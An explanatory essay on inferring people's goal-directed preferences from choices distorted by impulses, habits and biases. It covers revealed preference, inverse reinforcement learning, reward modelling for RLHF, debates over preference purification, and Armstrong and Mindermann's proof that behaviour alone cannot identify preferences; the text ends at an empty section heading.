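# Inferring goal-directed preferences from behavior shaped by impulses, habits and biases

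## How preferences are read from choices, and what goes wrong

Preference inference means using what people do to work out what they want. Economists use it to predict how car buyers would respond to a new tax. Engineers use it to build software that suggests a route home, or that answers questions in a way its users like. Both start from choices because, unlike wants, choices leave records.

People often do things that, by their own account, they do not want to do. They give in to cravings, misjudge how long a job will take, and repeat habits (responses that a situation triggers because the person has so often responded that way there). An analyst usually wants to recover the person's goal-directed preferences, meaning a ranking of outcomes that guides action through beliefs about what the action will bring about. Someone who packs an umbrella because she expects rain and wants to stay dry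 is acting on such a preference, but someone who finishes a bag of sweets because it is open on the desk may not be. The standard methods do not distinguish between these cases, so an analyst who applies them interprets both acts as the pursuit of a single objective.

### Revealed preference

The oldest formal method comes from economics. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference in terms of choice, without reference to mental states. The simplest such rule, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), counts X as at least as good as Y if the person picks X from some set of options that also contains Y. The Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference adds a consistency condition. If someone chooses X when Y is available, she must not choose Y and leave X from any other set containing both. Later economists showed how to construct a utility function, which assigns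 higher numbers to preferred options, from a finite list of consistent choices.

Consistency is a weak test for mistakes in choice. The encyclopedia gives the example of a guest who stays for tea when the alternative is going home, but goes home when the host also offers cocaine. Her choices break the axiom, but she has made no mistake, because she learned something about the host from the second offer. More importantly here, the test can miss real mistakes, since a person who gives in to the same craving every day never breaks the axiom.

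Some economists go further than Samuelson's rule and hold that a preference *is* a pattern in choice. On that view, no choice could go against a preference, so there would be no question of how to separate wants from cravings. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, argues against this view with the case of Sam, who eats a full spoon of wasabi believing it is avocado cream. No one can infer Sam's preference from that choice without knowing what Sam believed. Defenders reply that choices are the main evidence economists have, and that equating preference with choice removes a risky step of inference. But Beck points out that removing this step helps little if the predictions then fail, and anyone who concludes that Sam likes wasabi will predict Sam's later food choices badly.

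### The parts of a decision model

In an invented example, a person walks home past a shop on twenty evenings. On ten of them, a display of crisps (potato chips) is in view, and the person buys a bag on seven. On the other ten, a cloth covers the display, and the person buys a bag on two. This example is enough to introduce the vocabulary that machine learning researchers use.

A *state* is the situation the person is in, here whether the display is visible or covered. An *action* is something the person can do in that state, here buy or walk past. A *reward function* $r(s,a)$ gives a score to each action $a$ in each state $s$ and represents what the person is trying to obtain. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, which completely describes the person's behavior. The best estimate of this person's policy is to buy with probability 0.7 when the display is visible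 and 0.2 when it is covered.

The *planner* is the process, biases included, that turns a reward into a policy. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) represents it as a function that takes a reward function and a description of the world and returns a policy. The same reward can lead to very different behavior. If buying scores one point more than walking past, someone with a perfect planner buys every evening, someone with a noisy planner buys on most evenings, and someone whose planner overlooks the fruit stand next to the display never considers the apple. The analyst sees only the policy, so inferring the reward requires a *behavioral model*, an assumption about what the planner is like.

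The usual assumption is *Boltzmann rationality*: people choose better actions more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of the action's value.

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q(s,a'))}$$

Here $P(a \mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the actions $a'$ open to the person, so that the probabilities add up to one. $Q(s,a)$ is the total value of the action, which means its immediate reward plus whatever it makes possible later:

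$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

$T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. If buying crisps tonight doesn't affect tomorrow, the future term is the same for buying and for walking past, so the comparison depends only on the immediate rewards.

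The last symbol, $\beta$, sets how reliably the person picks the better action. At $\beta = 0$ the person chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows without limit, the probability of choosing the best action approaches 1. With a one-point advantage for crisps and $\beta = 1$, the person buys them on about 73 evenings in 100. Only the product $\beta Q$ enters the formula, so doubling all the values and halving $\beta$ leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Analysts therefore commonly fix $\beta$ at 1 and measure utility in the resulting units.

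*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives this formula for a person who settles for options that are, on average, within some margin of the best. The wider the margin, the lower the $\beta$. Economists derive the same formula by assuming that the person always picks the best option, but partly for reasons the analyst cannot see, such as a late lunch. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that if those hidden reasons follow a particular probability distribution, the choice probabilities are exactly the Boltzmann probabilities. An early Bayesian method in machine learning instead treated the scatter in choices as error. If someone unexpectedly chooses a bag of crisps, the economists' reading is that they wanted it, while the error reading is that they made a mistake. In a simple choice like this one, the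 two readings fit equally well.

### Running the model backwards

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behavior. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, posed the problem in 2000 for behavior that is already optimal. Later versions use the Boltzmann formula to allow for noise. Unlike a copied policy, which covers only the situations in the data, a reward function supports predictions about new situations and judgments about whether a change would leave the person better off. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of fitted 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

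There are two main ways to do the inversion. *Maximum likelihood* means trying out reward functions, computing for each how probable the observed choices would be, and keeping the one that makes them most probable. The *Bayesian* version starts from a prior, a probability for each candidate reward before any data, and multiplies it by the same likelihood:

$$P(r \mid \text{choices}) \propto P(\text{choices} \mid r)\, P(r)$$

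The result is a spread of plausible rewards instead of a single best one.

Now apply this to the crisps, with a model that gives the person one objective: a single utility $u$ for buying, relative to not buying, whatever the display looks like. The model has no use for the difference between the two kinds of evening, so the data collapse into 9 purchases on 20 evenings. If $p$ is the probability of buying, the likelihood is $p^9(1-p)^{11}$, which is highest at $p = 0.45$. Under the Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 1$, the logarithm of the odds of two actions equals the difference in their values, so

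$$u = \ln\frac{0.45}{0.55} \approx -0.20$$

A Bayesian who starts from a standard normal prior for $u$ gets a similar estimate, with a most probable value of about −0.17. Both estimates imply that the person mildly prefers to go without crisps and buys them a little less than half the time. This is not true in either situation, because the person buys on 70 percent of evenings in one and on 20 percent in the other.

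Worse, the inferred utility depends on how often the shopkeeper leaves the display in view. If the display had been in view on three evenings out of four, and the person had behaved exactly as before in each situation, the pooled share would have been 57.5 percent and the inferred utility about +0.30. The estimate would have changed from a mild dislike to a mild liking only because the display was in view more often.

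An obvious fix is to let the utility of buying differ between the two situations. The estimates are then about +0.85 with the display visible and −1.39 with it covered, and the observed choices are about fourteen times as probable as under the pooled model. No model can describe the behavior better, but this one is suspect as an account of what the person wants. It makes the person's aims depend on whether the display is visible, when the display may have worked as a temptation, as a reminder or in some other way.

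### Judgments as choices

*Reward modeling* applies the same reasoning to comparisons. Developers show a person two outputs of an AI system, record which one the person prefers, and fit a reward function to many such judgments. They then train the system to score well on it, a procedure that goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback. The standard link between reward and judgment is the Bradley–Terry model:

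$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{\exp(r(x,y_1))}{\exp(r(x,y_1)) + \exp(r(x,y_2))}$$

The left side is the probability that the person prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ for the prompt $x$. The equation is the Boltzmann formula with two options and $\beta = 1$. In the scheme of Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations and comparisons differ only in the set of options. A person demonstrating a task chooses among everything she could have done, while a person making a comparison chooses between two things on a screen.

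*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to large neural networks. Contractors compared pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, taking three to five seconds per comparison on average. The fitted rewards work like chess ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the odds that one beats the other. Because only differences matter, adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the predictions.

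The preference behind a judgment is often unclear. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) compares two answers to the question of who the South African president is. One names Jacob Zuma. The other, which the human judge preferred, names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change and that it is good to check. The judge may have rewarded the correct name, the caution or just the length. Comparisons also come from people in a hurry, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

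*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) stresses that the single score is itself a strong assumption. When the comparisons come from many people, the score depends on how the developers sampled and combined the judgments, so it is not a neutral "human preference". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes this point about the Bradley–Terry model in particular. Pooling people causes the same problem as pooling evenings in the crisps example.

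### Why more data does not help

All these methods allow for only one kind of error. Suppose the person prefers to walk past the shop, buying has a utility of −1.39 relative to walking past, and the purchases are random slips that follow the Boltzmann model. Over twenty evenings, the share of purchases could be 10 or 30 percent by chance. Over thousands, it settles near 20 percent, and the formula returns −1.39. With enough data, the slips don't distort the estimate, because the model already accounts for this kind of error.

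A *bias* is a systematic departure from the choices that would best serve a person's preferences. Because it pushes choices the same way each time, more observations make the analyst more confident in the wrong answer. If the record contains equal numbers of the two kinds of evening, the pooled crisps estimate stays near −0.20 however long the record is, while its standard error falls from about 0.45 after 20 evenings to about 0.014 after 20,000.

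*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit and regretting it. A model can predict this person's behavior very well and still be wrong about what the person values. With two options and any positive $\beta$, the Boltzmann model never gives the worse option a probability above one half. So if the only options are smoking and not smoking today, the model cannot describe a daily smoker who would rather not smoke, and it treats every additional cigarette as more evidence of a preference for smoking. The paper's restaurant experiments also show that what a person chooses most often need not be what the person values most.

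Adding more randomness to the model does not correct for a consistent bias. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10 percent chance that a contractor answers at random, which is sensible for slips of attention. But if judges prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one in 70 percent of comparisons, the plain Bradley–Terry model scores the wrong answer 0.85 higher. Allowing for random answers widens the gap to about 0.96, because the model then treats some of the votes for the right answer as random.

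Sometimes choices do not even show the direction of a person's error. Shah and colleagues describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month ahead, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after some sleepless nights. People who know students will say that the student underestimated the work. An observer who assumes only noisy rationality cannot distinguish this from the opposite explanation, that the student overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later. We rule out the second explanation using knowledge about people that came from somewhere other than this student's behavior.

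Rawat and Rust survey both economics and machine learning and find relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people who optimize imperfectly. An analyst attempting this must first say which preferences are the target, since "what the person really wants" has more than one meaning, and then work out what no amount of behavior could reveal about them. It makes sense only then to model the impulse, habit or bias, and to test how wrong the inference becomes if the model is wrong. Further evidence, such as ratings or commitments made in advance, can reduce the remaining uncertainty. Some will persist, and the analyst or the machine will have to act despite it.

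## Deciding which preferences are to be recovered

A smoker may feel a pull toward the pack on the table, enjoy the cigarette, plan to quit next month, and light up without noticing. The reward function an analyst infers will depend on which of these he treats as what she wants.

### Five influences on a choice

Five terms keep these facts apart, and for each there is an observation that helps to pick it out.

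| Influence | Definition | Observation that helps to pick it out |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed preference | A ranking of outcomes that guides action through beliefs | Correct a belief, or change the outcome's value, and the action changes at once |
| Incentive salience | The motivational pull that a reward or its cue acquires | Show or hide the cue, with the outcome unchanged, and the pull rises or fades |
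| Liking | The pleasure felt when a reward is consumed | Ask for a rating during consumption |
| Habit | A response triggered by a situation because it was repeated there | Make the outcome worthless, and the response continues for a time |
| Bias | A systematic error, measured against the person's preferences | Change the delay or correct a belief, and the choice moves although the preferences have not |

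Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, calls goal-directed preference cognitive wanting. He distinguishes it from incentive salience, which he writes as "wanting", in quotation marks, and which usually comes as a temporary peak of desire when a cue appears. The two normally work together, as when someone who plans to have lunch is also drawn by the smell from the kitchen. But they can conflict in addiction. According to Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, people can feel intense urges to take a drug that they sincerely want to quit and no longer expect to like much.

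The tests separate goals from cravings less reliably than the table implies. Hunger makes food cues more tempting as well as making food more valuable, so a person who ignores the crisps after dinner may have lost the goal of eating them, the craving for them, or both. Correcting a belief often works better. If a vegetarian learns that the crisps contain beef fat, purchases that served her goals should stop at once, but a craving may persist.

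Cues are also ambiguous, because they can provide information as well as create temptation. Robinson and Berridge cite flight attendants who smoke and typically feel no craving on a long flight until it is nearly over. The approach of landing may trigger the craving, but it is also an accurate sign that they can soon smoke. To separate the two effects in the crisps example, an analyst could remind the person every evening that the shop sells crisps. Any extra purchases when the display is in view would then be hard to attribute to information.

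If someone keeps acting in the same way after the outcome loses its value, that alone is weak evidence of habit. Robinson and Berridge point out that a craving can also persist. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that if an experimenter fails to make the outcome less attractive, goal-directed actions will look like habits. People also save effort by repeating a decision they remember making. *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits* (2025) distinguishes this from habit because it depends on memory of a particular episode. *Bad habits–good goals?* (2024) places responses on a continuum between habit and goal-directed control, so a single response can be partly habitual.

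Asking people helps reveal what they like and what they plan to do, but they do not always know what motivates them. In one experiment that Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They pressed the cocaine button more often, but insisted that both buttons were worthless and that they had tried them equally.

Bias differs from the other four because it is a relation between what a person chooses and what she prefers, rather than a process in her like a craving or a habit. Identifying a bias therefore requires first deciding which preferences count. In a field experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, workers chose snacks for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, picked more unhealthy snacks than those who chose just after lunch, even for delivery at the same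 hour. The time of choosing should not affect what someone eats a week later, but the experiment does not establish whether the mistake was choosing the unhealthy snack or the healthy one.

Some researchers would draw fewer distinctions. Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, holds that one specification of a reward explains both why we work to get it and the emotion we feel on receiving it. Ainslie (2017) attributes impulsive choice, including what others attribute to habit and incentive salience, to a single mechanism. In his account, people discount delayed rewards so steeply at short delays that they come to prefer a poorer option as it gets close. If he is right, a smoker who wants to quit has no separate craving system to filter out. Instead, her preference changes between the morning and her evening at the bar, and the analyst still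 has to decide which preference to recover.

### Four people and four targets

In 2022, 67.7 percent of the 28.8 million American adults who smoked wanted to quit and 53.3 percent tried, but only 8.8 percent succeeded, according to CDC's *Adult Smoking Cessation*, a survey analysis from the US public health agency. The *smoker who wants to quit* is therefore the typical case. The *contented smoker*, who buys just as many cigarettes, knows the risks and has no wish to stop, belongs to the remaining third, though some people in that group may have given up hope of quitting rather than be content to smoke.

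A third person *drives to the old office* a week after his firm has moved. He has no craving for the old building and knows the new address, so he would turn round if a passenger reminded him. A smoker can slip in the same way. Robinson and Berridge retell a story from the psychologist Guthrie, who was telling a visitor that eating an apple was a splendid way to avoid a smoke when the visitor pointed out that Guthrie was smoking. The fourth person *eats dessert and is glad of it*. The sight of the cake may well have triggered "wanting", but she also likes it and stands by the choice the next day, so she made no obvious mistake.

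The psychological definition picks out the goals that guide action through beliefs. This narrows the search but does not settle which goals should count, because people also plan to satisfy cravings. A smoker who wants to quit may work out at midnight which petrol station is still open, and Robinson and Berridge stress how much ingenuity people with addictions put into getting drugs.

Economists have proposed several ways to decide which preferences to recover. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) surveys many of them. One approach recovers the *long-run self's utility*. It models a person as a far-sighted planner and an impulsive or automatic system, and takes the planner's objective as the person's own. Another recovers *preferences corrected for error*. Thaler and Sunstein's book *Nudge* describes bad decisions as those people would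 not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Kőszegi and Rabin correct only beliefs. They infer from a person's bets what she thinks is likely, compare that with the true frequencies, and work out what she would have chosen had she known them.

A third target is what the person *endorses on reflection*. The philosopher Daniel Hausman defines a preference as a ranking someone makes after thinking about everything she considers relevant. Reflection can include meta-preferences, such as wanting not to want a cigarette. Finally, an analyst can give *all choices equal weight*, as the standard methods do.

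| Target | Smoker who wants to quit | Contented smoker | Driver to the old office | Glad dessert eater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run self's utility | Quit | Quit, if the model treats the pleasure as temptation | New office | Skip it, on the same condition |
| Corrected for error | Quit, if giving in to a craving is an error | Smoke | New office | Eat it, if nothing misled her |
| Endorsed on reflection | Quit | Smoke | New office | Eat it |
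| All choices alike | Smoke | Smoke | Old office | Eat it |

The driver is the easy case because only the last target gives the wrong preference for him. The long-run target can conflict with the choices of the contented smoker and the dessert eater, even though neither has any complaint about their own behavior. Whether it does depends on how much weight the modeler has the planner give to present pleasure. Correction for error depends just as heavily on which errors are on the list. If the list includes failures of self-control, the first smoker's preference is to quit. If the analyst corrects only the smoker's beliefs, as Kőszegi and Rabin do, and she already knows the risks, her preference is to smoke.

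The two smokers can have identical purchase records. Three of the four targets can still differ between them, so whatever justifies the difference must come from outside those records.

### The inner rational agent

Infante and colleagues think the problem is more fundamental than choosing which preferences to recover. Following Hausman, they call the attempt to remove errors from choices *preference purification*, and they argue that it assumes something for which psychologists have no evidence. Their running example is Joe, who takes either cake or fruit, depending on which the cafeteria displays more prominently, and would pay a little extra for it.

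1. Economists apply purification where choices depend on things that have little or no bearing on the person's interests, such as the position of a cake on a counter.
2. The standard they use is the person's latent preferences, meaning the ones she would reveal if she had no limits of attention, information, cognitive ability or self-control.
3. These preferences are her own subjective judgments. They need not follow any outside scale, such as price or health.
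4. To give the economist a usable answer, latent preferences must stay the same across contexts. If the corrected preference also changed with the position of the cake, it could not tell the cafeteria where to put the cake.
5. Each person must therefore have a capacity for error-free reasoning that produces a coherent ranking, even if her behavior never displays it. Infante and colleagues call this capacity the inner rational agent.
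6. No known psychological theory describes such a capacity, and sound reasoning may in any case leave some options unranked.

The third step matters more than it may appear. When energy suppliers sell an identical product at different tariffs, a customer who pays more than she needs to has made a mistake, as Infante and colleagues accept. The tariffs can be ranked by price, but no similar measure ranks cake against fruit for someone who cares about both pleasure and health.

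Infante and colleagues doubt that the inner agent can be found in the slow, reflective "System 2" of popular psychology. They say System 2 evolved later than the fast, automatic System 1 and seems mainly to support it, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to make coherent decisions by itself. Psychologists can also explain Joe's choices by how the display directs his attention, and calling one distribution of attention "correct" adds nothing to that explanation.

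To support the last step, they imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes but Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. Suppose this knowledge doesn't determine which is better overall. He still feels drawn to whichever is in front, and he breaks no rule of reasoning if he takes it. If he insisted on a fixed ranking, he would have to make one up, and that ranking could hardly have been hidden in Joe all along.

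The same worry applies to a statistical procedure that looks much more scientific. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker consider a physician who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. They fit a model with biases to the answers, reset the bias parameters to their rational values and keep the remaining utilities. Infante and colleagues test this on the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a certain \$500,000 to a gamble with a 10 percent chance of \$2,500,000, an 89 percent chance of \$500,000 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10 percent chance of \$2,500,000 to an 11 percent chance of \$500,000. With amounts in millions and $u(0)=0$, expected utility theory requires for these two choices

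$$0.11\,u(0.5) > 0.10\,u(2.5) \quad\text{and}\quad 0.10\,u(2.5) > 0.11\,u(0.5),$$

which cannot both hold. A model that replaces each probability $p$ with a decision weight $w(p)$ can fit both choices if $w(1)-w(0.99)$ is sufficiently larger than $w(0.11)-w(0.10)$. The correction then sets $w(p)=p$ and declares one of the choices an error.

But the people choosing knew every probability. Someone who has just read that an outcome has a 1 percent chance will say so if asked. Choosing *as if* she held a false belief is no evidence that she holds one. Anyone who fits a model of a biased planner to behavior and then removes the bias makes the same inference, and a good fit cannot justify it.

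### Hausman's reply and Sugden's alternative

In *On the Econ within*, Hausman (2016) questions three objections to purified preferences: that they have no psychological basis, that there is little evidence about them, and that policy should make it easier for people to choose instead of satisfying these preferences. His main example is Joe, who cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman argues that we can infer from these facts that Joe prefers fruit, without supposing that an inner agent has weighed all the considerations.

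In a 2016 rejoinder with the same main title, Infante and colleagues described Joe's character in more detail. Their Joe values health, but also small pleasures, and he thinks there is a place in life for spontaneity. He regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but if he had brought too little money for cake, he would have regretted the fruit while he was in the cafeteria. Asking him which of these moments represents his true self doesn't help, because his answer may also depend on where he is.

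Each side seems to be right about a different version of Joe. If someone wakes up wanting to quit smoking, and still wants to quit at work and even while lighting a cigarette, then his regret, his attempts to stop and his stated plans are all consistent with one another. An analyst can infer that he prefers to quit without assuming a perfect reasoner hidden inside him. The dessert eater could be much more like the Joe of the rejoinder. Infante and colleagues refute the assumption that a coherent preference always underlies inconsistent choices, but an analyst can still find one in particular cases.

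A defender of purification can also drop the psychological claim that an inner agent produces coherent attitudes, and define the target as the coherent set of attitudes closest to the person's actual ones. This definition gives a fairly clear answer for the smoker who wants to quit, but for Joe two sets may be equally close, one ranking cake first and the other ranking fruit first.

Sugden would give up the search for preferences to recover. Sugden (2004), in *The opportunity criterion*, assesses economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people, without assuming that preferences are coherent, on the grounds that opportunity and responsibility have moral value. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, which defends his 2018 book, he puts opportunity before welfare and before ingredients of well-being such as health. Most welfare economists address an imagined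 planner, but Sugden addresses citizens, who may want public officials to respect their choices even when they know that those choices vary with context.

This avoids guessing at Joe's true self, but it doesn't fit the first smoker well, since she might be grateful to a shop that refused to serve her. *Taking psychology seriously*, a critique based on self-determination theory, calls the proposal a step in the right direction but says it draws too little on psychology. The criterion also offers little help to someone building a recommender system, because a larger menu still has to appear in some order, and people like Joe respond to the order.

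### Preferences made in the act of choosing

Joe's case suggests a more radical possibility, that people often work out what they prefer only when someone asks. In an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, students who chose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of \$3.12. Students who were given the mug first wanted \$7.12 to sell it back, even though both groups could go home with the same things. Similarly, for some pairs of options, people choose one but put a higher price on the other, and neither choosing nor pricing is obviously the biased method.

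In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) bring together findings of this kind from psychology, economics and sociology. They describe preferences as layered, from momentary urges through practical goals to identities and values, and as changing with age, bodily state and experience. On their account, measuring a preference also helps to form it. They conclude that designers of AI systems should consider how a system changes what its users want, as well as how well it satisfies what they want now.

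The evidence supports this view more strongly for some preferences than for others. Kanwal and Tran themselves report that making a choice changes later preferences most often when the initial ones were weak or uncertain. Few people have a firm view of what a mug is worth, so asking them may well create the preference they report. But a smoker who has tried to quit six times wanted to quit long before an analyst asked her.

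### What is left to infer

A model can still predict Joe's choices by assigning one probability to his choosing cake when it is in front and another when it is at the back.

Judging what would be better for someone requires more, but a partial ranking may be enough. Bernheim and Rangel propose ranking two options only when the person's choices between them agree across contexts. Suppose one student behaved like both mug groups, valuing the mug at \$3.12 when choosing between it and money, and at \$7.12 when selling it. The rule ranks the mug above \$3 and below \$8, but does not rank it against \$5 because her choices there conflict.

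To leave fewer cases unranked, Bernheim and Rangel suggest discarding choices made when something impaired the person's attention, information processing or self-control. But the analyst then has to make assumptions about which choices were impaired. In the crisps example, the person usually buys when the display is visible and usually walks past when a cloth covers it, so the choices conflict. An analyst who thinks the display overpowers self-control will discard the evenings when it was visible and conclude that the person prefers to go without. One who thinks the cloth made the person overlook the crisps will discard the covered evenings and conclude that the person prefers to buy them. The data from the twenty evenings fit both assumptions equally well.

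Sometimes a complete ranking is unavoidable, as it is for the physician with the unconscious patient. Infante and colleagues accept building one, as long as nobody claims to have discovered it. They compare it to a model of unemployment that gives every job seeker a single home. Some people have two homes and some have none, so the economist assigns them one by a more or less arbitrary rule, without claiming to know where they really live.

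## What behavior alone cannot settle

Suppose an analyst has chosen which preferences to recover and has a complete record of what a person does in every situation. A preference is *identifiable* if this record and the analyst's stated assumptions determine it uniquely, and *partially identifiable* if they only narrow it to a set of candidates. Watching the person for longer cannot shrink that set, because the record is already complete.

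### Three sources of ambiguity

Some ambiguity comes only from the choice of units. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that multiplying a reward function by a positive number, or adding the same amount to every state, never changes what an optimal agent does. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same behavior in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so an analyst can set the lowest reward to 0 and the highest to 1.

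Having too few environments is a more serious problem. If a driver always takes the coast road home, and it is both the fastest and the prettiest route, nobody can tell from her choice whether she cares about speed or scenery. Roadworks that slowed the coast road would help separate the two. Amin and Singh prove that if an experimenter can change where each action leads, a small number of experiments, growing only logarithmically, is enough to recover an optimal agent's reward for every state, up to the choice of units. The exception is an agent whose reward is the same everywhere, because it has no reason to prefer any action and may happen to behave exactly like an agent that does.

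The third source of ambiguity is the planner. Amin and Singh's method eliminates rewards that don't fit the driver's behavior. If an optimal driver with a certain reward would have turned left, and this driver turns right, the experimenter rules that reward out. But if the driver may misread maps or follow an old habit, the experimenter doesn't know what a driver with that reward would have done, and so can't rule it out. Adding environments doesn't help, because the same problem arises in each one. The ambiguity about units also remains, but it doesn't affect how a person ranks outcomes.

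### Any reward can explain any behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a formal version of this worry. They describe a person as a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is the reward function and $p$ is the planner that turns a reward function into behavior. The pair is compatible with a policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. To set aside the problem of limited data, they assume that the analyst already knows the whole policy and how the environment works.

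The theorem is that for any policy $\pi$ and any reward $R$, there is a planner $p$ such that $p(R) = \pi$. To prove it, let $p$ be the planner that returns $\pi$ whatever reward it receives. This planner is useless as a model of human psychology, but no observation counts against it, because it predicts everything the person does.

A Bayesian analyst runs into the same difficulty when trying to write down a likelihood:

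$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\, P(p)$$

$P(p)$ is the probability that the analyst assigns to each planner before seeing any behavior. Without it, the analyst cannot calculate the left side. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Hume's argument that what ought to be does not follow from what is.

Armstrong and Mindermann use policies that give one action per state, so in this test case the crisps buyer always buys when the display is visible and always walks past when a cloth covers it. At least five accounts fit this behavior. In each cell of the table, the first number is the reward for buying and the second is the reward for walking past.

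| Account | Planner | Display visible | Display covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Buys if the display is visible and walks past if not, whatever the reward | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Greedy | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Anti-greedy | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1, 0 | 0, −1 |
| Tempted | Takes the better action, but always buys if the display is visible | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
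| Forgetful | Takes the better action, but always walks past if the display is covered | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs degenerate. The indifferent buyer wants nothing, the greedy buyer wants to do exactly what he does, and the anti-greedy buyer gets everything wrong. The two sensible accounts, that the buyer is tempted or that he is forgetful, match the reasons an analyst following Bernheim and Rangel might give for discarding the evidence from one kind of evening. A shopkeeper who wished the buyer well would leave the cloth on if he were tempted and take it off if he were forgetful.

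*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an online essay, explains why this ambiguity matters more for preferences than for physics. An engineer could use either general relativity or a theory in which invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts, because the two make the same predictions. Two accounts of someone's preferences can also predict the same behavior, but an AI system that acts on one will behave very differently from a system that acts on the other. A commenter on the essay gives the example of one system that infers that a coffee drinker would rather drink less and is making a mistake. Another system infers that people want heroin, since they would enjoy it, and are mistaken not to try it.

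### How costly the wrong reward can be

A policy's *regret* is how much less value it earns under the true reward than the best policy would. Armstrong and Mindermann adopt a result from Everitt and colleagues that, whatever policy an assistant follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest possible regret.

This is because a reward $R$ and its negative $-R$ are both candidates. Let $V(\pi)$ be the value of the assistant's policy under $R$, and let $V_{\max}$ and $V_{\min}$ be the values of the best and worst policies. Under $R$, the regret is $V_{\max} - V(\pi)$. Under $-R$ the best and worst policies change places, so the regret is $V(\pi) - V_{\min}$. The two add up to a fixed amount:

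$$\big(V_{\max} - V(\pi)\big) + \big(V(\pi) - V_{\min}\big) = V_{\max} - V_{\min}$$

So at least one of them must be half of $V_{\max} - V_{\min}$ or more. Choosing the $R$ with the widest gap gives the result. If crisps are worth +1 and going without is worth −1, or the other way round, an assistant that always delivers crisps risks a regret of 2. One that tosses a coin has an expected regret of 1 in either case, and no policy can guarantee less.

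### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simpler one, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this rule is not enough to infer a person's preferences from their behavior. They measure the complexity of an object by its Kolmogorov complexity $K$, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Their argument has four steps.

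1. Anyone who has a compatible pair can get the policy by applying the planner to the reward, which takes very little extra code. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Anyone who has the policy can build each degenerate pair with a few more lines of code. The greedy pair, for instance, needs only a rule that scores an action 1 if the policy would choose it and 0 otherwise, plus a search for the highest score.
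3. Each degenerate pair is therefore within some constant $c$ of the simplest compatible pair, where $c$ is the cost of those few lines.
4. The pair that people would consider reasonable is probably not that simple, because it contains detailed information about which actions are mistakes and how bad they are.

A separate result holds without the fourth step. For any planner $p$, let $-p$ be the planner that flips the sign of the reward and then applies $p$. If $(p, R)$ fits the behavior, so does $(-p, -R)$, because the two minus signs cancel. The second pair has exactly the opposite reward and is only a couple of negations longer.

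Other measures of simplicity do not solve the problem either. Counting running time as well as program length does not penalize the indifferent pair, which runs as fast as the policy. Requiring a simple reward favors the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero everywhere, and requiring a simple planner favors the greedy pair.

### How strong the argument is

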